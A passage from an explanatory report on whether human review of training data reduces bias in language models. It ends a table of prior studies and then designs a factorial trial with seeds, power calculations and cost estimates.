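| Preference training | Rating or comparing answers | Ali and colleagues | Who rated, and how their ratings were combined | The effect on stereotypes and unequal treatment |
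| Preference training with written rules | Public drafting of a constitution | Huang and colleagues' pair of models | Who wrote the rules | Whether the lower bias would recur in other training runs |
| Reward model | Testing with counterfactual pairs | Bharadwaj and colleagues' corrected reward models | Extra training pairs | Whether the final language model is less biased |
| Release | Red teaming and expert testing | OpenAI's account of the GPT-4o update | Nothing | How often testers prevent a biased release |
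| Use | Overruling recommendations | Kaya and Bogers; Gaudeul and colleagues | Whether recruiters opened the list (their own choice); which AI gave advice | What happens when an employer adds a reviewer at random |

### Designing the missing trial

A direct test would be to train the same small model with human review switched on or off independently for the pretraining text, the SFT examples and the preference labels. This gives eight versions, and training each with two random seeds takes 16 runs.

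All three comparisons use every run. To measure the effect of reviewing the SFT examples, for instance, the researchers compare the eight models trained on reviewed examples to the eight trained on unreviewed ones. Both groups have the same mix of the other two kinds of review, so those effects cancel out.

The number of runs needed depends on how much scores vary by chance between runs. For the small Pythia model described earlier, the standard deviation between seeds was 1.21 points on a stereotype test. With the same error rates as in the earlier calculation for prompts, detecting an effect of 2 points takes

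n = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × 1.21² ÷ 2² ≈ 6 runs on each side.

The design has eight. The extra two are useful because testing three stages at once makes a false alarm more likely, and the standard correction raises the requirement to about eight. The formula also assumes the variation between seeds is known, but the researchers would have to estimate it from a small number of runs, so a few more would be sensible.

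Researchers need to define "review off" carefully. If reviewers delete 5 per cent of the SFT examples, the unreviewed version should lose a random 5 per cent. Otherwise, researchers could not tell whether any benefit came from the reviewers' judgment or from having less data. Similarly, both versions of the preference data could start with the same labels from an AI judge, which people then correct in one version only.

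The precautions for comparing checkpoints apply here too, including several kinds of bias test and labellers who do not know which model wrote each output. The researchers should also choose the main test in advance and check whether review has weakened the models' general abilities.

### What the trial would leave out

Sixteen runs are too few to show reliably whether one kind of review works better in combination with another, for example whether reviewing preference labels helps only if the SFT examples are clean. Detecting a 2-point difference of this kind takes about 46 runs, so six seeds for each version (48 runs) would be a reasonable design.

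The trial would also provide little evidence about other reviewers if one team did all the work. Suppose the effect of review varies between equally qualified teams with a standard deviation of 1 point. With a single team, using more seeds would not reduce that uncertainty. Averaging over four teams, each reviewing its own copy of the data, would reduce it to half a point. Reviewing 20,000 SFT examples at a minute each takes one person about eight weeks, so adding teams would be feasible for a small dataset.

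Larger models may respond differently to the same review, and the variation between seeds may be larger or smaller than in Pythia. A full trial on one would be expensive. At 56 days per run, training Olmo 3 Think 32B 16 times would take almost two and a half years on the same hardware.

Developers could shorten the trial by starting from one finished base model and testing review only at the two post-training stages. Four versions with four seeds each would take about five months at roughly nine days per run. Repeated runs are already practical for smaller models. Ferrara and colleagues used three seeds for each of their main results, with models of up to 8 billion parameters. The shorter trial could not test review of the pretraining text, and its results might not hold for another base model.
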